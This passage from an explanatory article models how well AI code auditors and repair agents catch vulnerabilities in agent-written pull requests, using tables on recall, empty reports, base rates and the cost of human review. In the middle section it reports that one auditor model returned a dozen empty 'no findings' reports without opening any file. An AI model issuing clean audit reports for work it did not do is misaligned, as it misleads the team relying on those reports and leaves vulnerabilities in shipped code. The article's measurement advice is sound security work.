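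Suppose the team merges 1,000 changes, 5% of them are vulnerable, and the auditor's recall is 76%. Of the 50 vulnerabilities, the auditor finds 38 and misses 12. If every repair works, only those 12 remain in the code. If only 61% of the repairs work, about 15 of the 38 also remain, for a total of about 27.

This is an illustration, because the rates come from different tests. The 76% is GPT-6 sol's recall on SecPRBench, the 61% is the share of Claude Opus 4.7's repairs that passed the maintainers' added tests, and the 5% is an assumption. The 61% may also be too low, since a repair can remove a flaw and still fail those tests. Other combinations give these results:

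| Recall | Repairs that hold | Escaped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No auditor | n/a | 50 |
| 76% | 100% | 12 |
| 76% | 90% | 16 |
| 76% | 61% | 27 |
| 90% | 61% | 23 |
| 100% | 61% | 20 |

If 61% of repairs work, even an auditor that finds every vulnerability leaves 20 in the code. Better repairs would therefore help this team more than a better auditor.

A pipeline that removes 46% of vulnerabilities (0.76 × 0.61) can still leave a team worse off if it leads the team to merge more code. If the team merged 2,000 changes instead of 1,000, about 54 vulnerabilities would escape, compared with 50 from 1,000 changes with no auditor. Growth on that scale is realistic. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub's report that monthly commits (saved sets of edits) on its platform rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

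The formula also leaves out vulnerabilities that the developer agent adds. Low precision can increase their number as well as waste time, because each false finding may prompt another edit. GPT-6 sol filed an average of 2.7 findings per repaired change in SecPRBench. At the same rate on ordinary changes, it would send the developer agent about 2,700 findings from 1,000 changes. If the developer agent acted on all of them and one edit in 200 introduced a vulnerability, it would add about 14 vulnerabilities, more than the 12 that the auditor missed.

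### What an empty report means

An auditor returns empty reports on some vulnerable changes as well as on safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a change is vulnerable when its report is empty:

P(vulnerable, given an empty report) = v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Here a is the share of vulnerable changes that get an empty report, and b is the share of safe changes that do. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 returned empty reports on about 35% of the vulnerable changes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not test it on safe changes, so the 80% used for b below is an assumption. With 4,000 changes, 5% of them vulnerable, the expected counts are:

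| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Empty report | 70 | 3,040 | 3,110 |
| At least one finding | 130 | 760 | 890 |

Of the 3,110 changes with an empty report, 70 (about 2.3%) are vulnerable. An empty report therefore lowers the risk from 5% to 2.3%, which is useful but far from showing that a change is safe.

How far an empty report lowers the risk that a change is vulnerable depends on how often vulnerable changes get one relative to safe changes. Opus 4.7 returned empty reports on roughly 70% of Airbnb's vulnerable changes. If it did so on 80% of safe ones, an empty report would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.4%.

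SecPRBench allows a rough comparison of auditors, because Yang and colleagues also recorded how often each one returned an empty report on the repaired changes. The last column treats those repaired changes as safe and assumes that 5% of changes are vulnerable:

| Auditor | Empty reports, vulnerable changes | Empty reports, repaired changes | Risk after an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 14.7% | 0.8% |
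| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 5.3% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 15.5% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex Security | 27.2% | 45.7% | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

An empty report from Opus 5.5 is fairly good evidence that a change is safe, while one from MiniMax M3 is very weak evidence. The 2.3% for Opus 5.5 is based on only six empty reports, however. Opus 5.5 returned an empty report on only about one in seven of the repaired changes, so most changes would still go to the developer agent with a list of findings. An auditor would probably return more empty reports on ordinary changes, because the repaired changes may contain other flaws and all of them touch code that has had a security problem.

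A team can't tell from an empty report how carefully the auditor looked, but it can check the harness's log. Opus 4.7 returned 12 of its empty reports at Airbnb without opening a file, and a team should treat such a report as if no audit had taken place.

Some changes that got findings also remain vulnerable after repair. In the example of 4,000 changes, GPT-5.5's recall of 52.5% means that it correctly diagnosed 105 of the 200 vulnerabilities. It reported a different problem on another 25 vulnerable changes. If 61% of repairs hold, 41 of the 105 correctly diagnosed vulnerabilities remain, along with the 25 misdiagnosed ones. That leaves 66 of the 890 changes with findings, or 7.4%, still vulnerable.

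On these assumptions, a change that the auditor flagged and the developer agent repaired is three times as likely to be vulnerable as one with an empty report. The repaired change is also riskier than the average change before any audit. A person with only a few hours should therefore start with the repaired changes. Reading only those would still miss the 70 vulnerable changes that got an empty report, about half of the total.

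### How many changes are vulnerable

The 5% in these examples is a guess, and published figures are poor replacements because they measure different things. At the low end, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. That figure covers all bugs, not only vulnerabilities, and it is per commit, while a pull request can contain several commits. If each of five commits had an independent 1.2% chance of introducing a bug, a pull request made up of them would have a 5.9% chance of containing at least one bug.

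OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from more than 1.2 million commits, together just under one per 100 commits. OpenAI does not say how many of these findings proved real. The count also leaves out less severe flaws and any the tool missed. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of one group of agent-written pull requests, found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that fixed one flaw and introduced another would count as no change.

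Other studies give much higher rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis in which 12.1% of the public Python files on GitHub attributed to AI tools contained a detectable weakness, and a study in which 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests. Neither figure is a share of changes, and attackers can't exploit every weakness. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 commits, but some of those patterns might become dangerous only after later changes.

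The highest figure, 87%, comes from DryRun Security, a company that sells a code review agent. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build two applications, a children's allergy tracker and a browser racing game. DryRun's tool reported at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests.

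The 87% figure is not a reliable base rate for other teams. Both applications were new, and the agents were adding whole features such as player logins and multiplayer games, while an established product also gets many small edits. The prompts contained no security guidance. DryRun used its own tool to determine what counted as a vulnerability, and Help Net Security mentions no independent check. Thirty pull requests from three agents building the same two applications are less informative than 30 unrelated ones. Newer models have also replaced the ones DryRun used.

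The study is more useful for showing what kinds of flaws agents introduce. All three agents left out access checks in both applications. In the racing game, they wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but never applied it to WebSocket connections, which stay open so the browser and server can exchange messages. The pull request that added logins and saved games was the riskiest for every agent, so the base rate can vary widely between changes in a single project.

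The choice of base rate matters more than most differences between auditors. The next table keeps the earlier rates (76% recall and 61% of repairs for the second column, 35% and 80% empty reports for the third) and varies only the share of vulnerable changes:

| Changes that are vulnerable | Escaped per 1,000 changes | Risk after an empty report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 27 | 2.3% |
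| 15% | 80 | 7.2% |
| 87% | 467 | 75% |

A team can make a rough estimate of its own base rate from the vulnerabilities that its auditor finds and a person confirms:

v ≈ confirmed vulnerabilities / (changes audited × recall)

If the shop's auditor finds 19 confirmed vulnerabilities in 1,000 changes and its recall is 76%, the total is about 25, or 2.5% of changes. This estimate depends on the recall figure, so if true recall on the shop's code were 38%, the same 19 findings would imply a total of 50, or 5% of changes.

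### When a human reader is worth the cost

The earlier rule for when a person should read a change becomes simpler if q stands for the chance that the change still contains a vulnerability after audit and repair:

q × h × L > c

As before, h is the reader's chance of finding the vulnerability, L is the average loss if it escapes, and c is the cost of reading. The average includes vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. If attackers exploit one in ten escaped login flaws and each attack costs the shop $10 million, L is $1 million.

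The table applies the rule to two invented changes, one that rewords a button label and one that rewrites part of the login system. As before, the pipeline removes 46% of vulnerabilities, and a person who reads the code after the auditor finds 20% of the rest.

| | Text label | Login system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a vulnerability before the audit | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance after audit and repair (q) | 0.0054% | 2.7% |
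| Chance that the reader finds it (h) | 20% | 20% |
| Average loss (L) | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected saving from reading | $0.54 | about $5,400 |
| Cost of reading (c) | $5 | $200 |

Reading the label costs about nine times what it saves. Reading the login change saves about 27 times its cost, and would pay for itself even if the reader found fewer than one in 100 of the remaining vulnerabilities.

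The login change would still be worth reading after an empty report. Reading is worthwhile until the chance of a vulnerability falls below c / (h × L), which is 0.1% here. If an auditor returns empty reports on 80% of safe changes, an empty report would lower the risk from 5% to 0.1% only if the auditor also returned them on no more than about 1.5% of vulnerable changes. GPT-5.5 returned them on 35% of vulnerable changes at Airbnb.

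Skipping review of a label change is safe only if the change really is just to a label. At Airbnb, one-line edits and new feature switches were among the changes that most often introduced authorisation flaws. If one in 1,000 of the changes that the shop files as labels were actually as risky as a change to the login system, having a person read them all would save an average of about $5.90 per change, slightly more than the reading costs. That assumes a three-minute review would work as well as a two-hour one, which is unlikely. A better remedy is to sort the changes with ordinary code, for instance by exempting a change from review only if it edits just the file that holds the website's wording.

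The same rule applies to any extra check. If 5% of changes are vulnerable, getting Defending Code's higher recall instead of Claude Code's would cost about $860 per extra vulnerability found ($3.30 / (0.05 × 0.077)). The human reader of the login system costs about $37,000 per vulnerability found. A team would normally buy the cheaper check first and then work out whether a reader is still worth the money. At an average loss of $1 million, the reader would still be worth it unless the extra audit left very little for a person to find.

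### How a team can test its own auditor

The shop's team can replace these borrowed rates with its own by running the pipeline on vulnerabilities it already knows about. If its list of 20 is too short, it can add more by writing vulnerable changes that nobody will merge. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri propose enlarging Airbnb's set this way. The team doesn't have to work out which old change introduced a vulnerability if it wrote the vulnerability itself.

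As in the test proposed earlier, the auditor should work under its everyday conditions and get credit for a vulnerability only if it identifies the right cause. If the developer agent then repairs what the auditor reported, the team can measure r × f directly on its own code, as the share of the vulnerabilities that are gone.

The number of cases limits what the team can conclude. An auditor with a true recall of 95% would find all of 59 independent cases with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the shop's auditor does find all 59, the team can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. In general, the number of cases needed to support a recall of R, if the auditor misses none, is:

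n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up

| Recall to support, at 95% confidence | Cases needed if the auditor misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Few teams have 299 known vulnerabilities to test an auditor on, so few could support a claim of 99% recall. An auditor with a recall near 76% would almost certainly miss some of 59 known vulnerabilities, and the team would then report its recall as a range. For a measured recall of 76%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way with 20 known vulnerabilities, 11 with 59 and 5 with 299.

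These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If the 59 cases are copies of 12 mistakes, such as the same missing ownership check on several pages, and the auditor finds either all the copies of a mistake or none, the team has only 12 independent results. A perfect score then supports a recall of at least 78% rather than 95%.

The cases also have to resemble the vulnerabilities that the team's own changes introduce, and planted flaws can easily be too simple. PRGuard identified all 37 removed protections, which alone would support a recall of at least 92%, but it identified only three of seven flaws where a necessary protection had never been added. A team that plants flaws by deleting checks would learn little about how well its auditor detects when the developer agent has left out a necessary check.

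Vendors' figures should be read with the same caution. DryRun reports that its tool found 88% of planted vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's own test repositories, but Codex Security, the product that Aardvark became, found 47.5% of those in SecPRBench. The versions and settings differ, so the lower result doesn't mean that the earlier figure was wrong, but buyers should not expect 92% on their own code.

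Past vulnerabilities are also a biased sample, because outside researchers and security testers look for some types more than others. Authorisation flaws were so common in Airbnb's records that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri divided the cases into authorisation flaws and all others, then sampled from each group. They acknowledge that they chose the mix partly by judgement. A team whose developer agent writes mostly payment code might choose a different mix.

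The team should also run the auditor on changes that are probably safe, such as old ones in heavily used code where nobody has found a flaw. The result would replace the assumed 80% in the calculation for empty reports. The team should set aside some cases and never use them to improve the prompt.

One round of testing is not enough, because results vary between runs and, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note, a provider can update a model without changing the name customers use to request it. Changing the prompt, harness or developer agent can also alter the result, so the team should repeat the test after each such change.

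### Why unknown flaws may be harder to find

Even a large and varied test contains only vulnerabilities that somebody has found or planted. Suppose the shop's codebase has the 60 easy and 40 hard vulnerabilities from the earlier example, and the auditor finds 90% of easy ones and 10% of hard ones. Over the years, people have found 50 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, and the team uses these 55 as its test:

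| | Easy | Hard | Auditor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities (the test) | 50 | 5 | 83% |
| Unknown vulnerabilities | 10 | 35 | 28% |
| All vulnerabilities | 60 | 40 | 58% |

The team measures a recall of 83% on known vulnerabilities, but the auditor finds only 28% of those that nobody knows about yet. A larger sample of known vulnerabilities would narrow the margin of error around 83% without bringing the estimate closer to 28%.

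The bias is probably smaller for new changes than for old code, because people have not yet removed the easy flaws from them. The team can gauge its size by recording every vulnerability found after the auditor has approved a change, including those found by customers, attackers or outside testers. If most are of types that the test hardly covers, the team should add those types to the test and lower its estimate of recall. All these estimates apply only to accidental flaws, not to flaws that someone has deliberately hidden.
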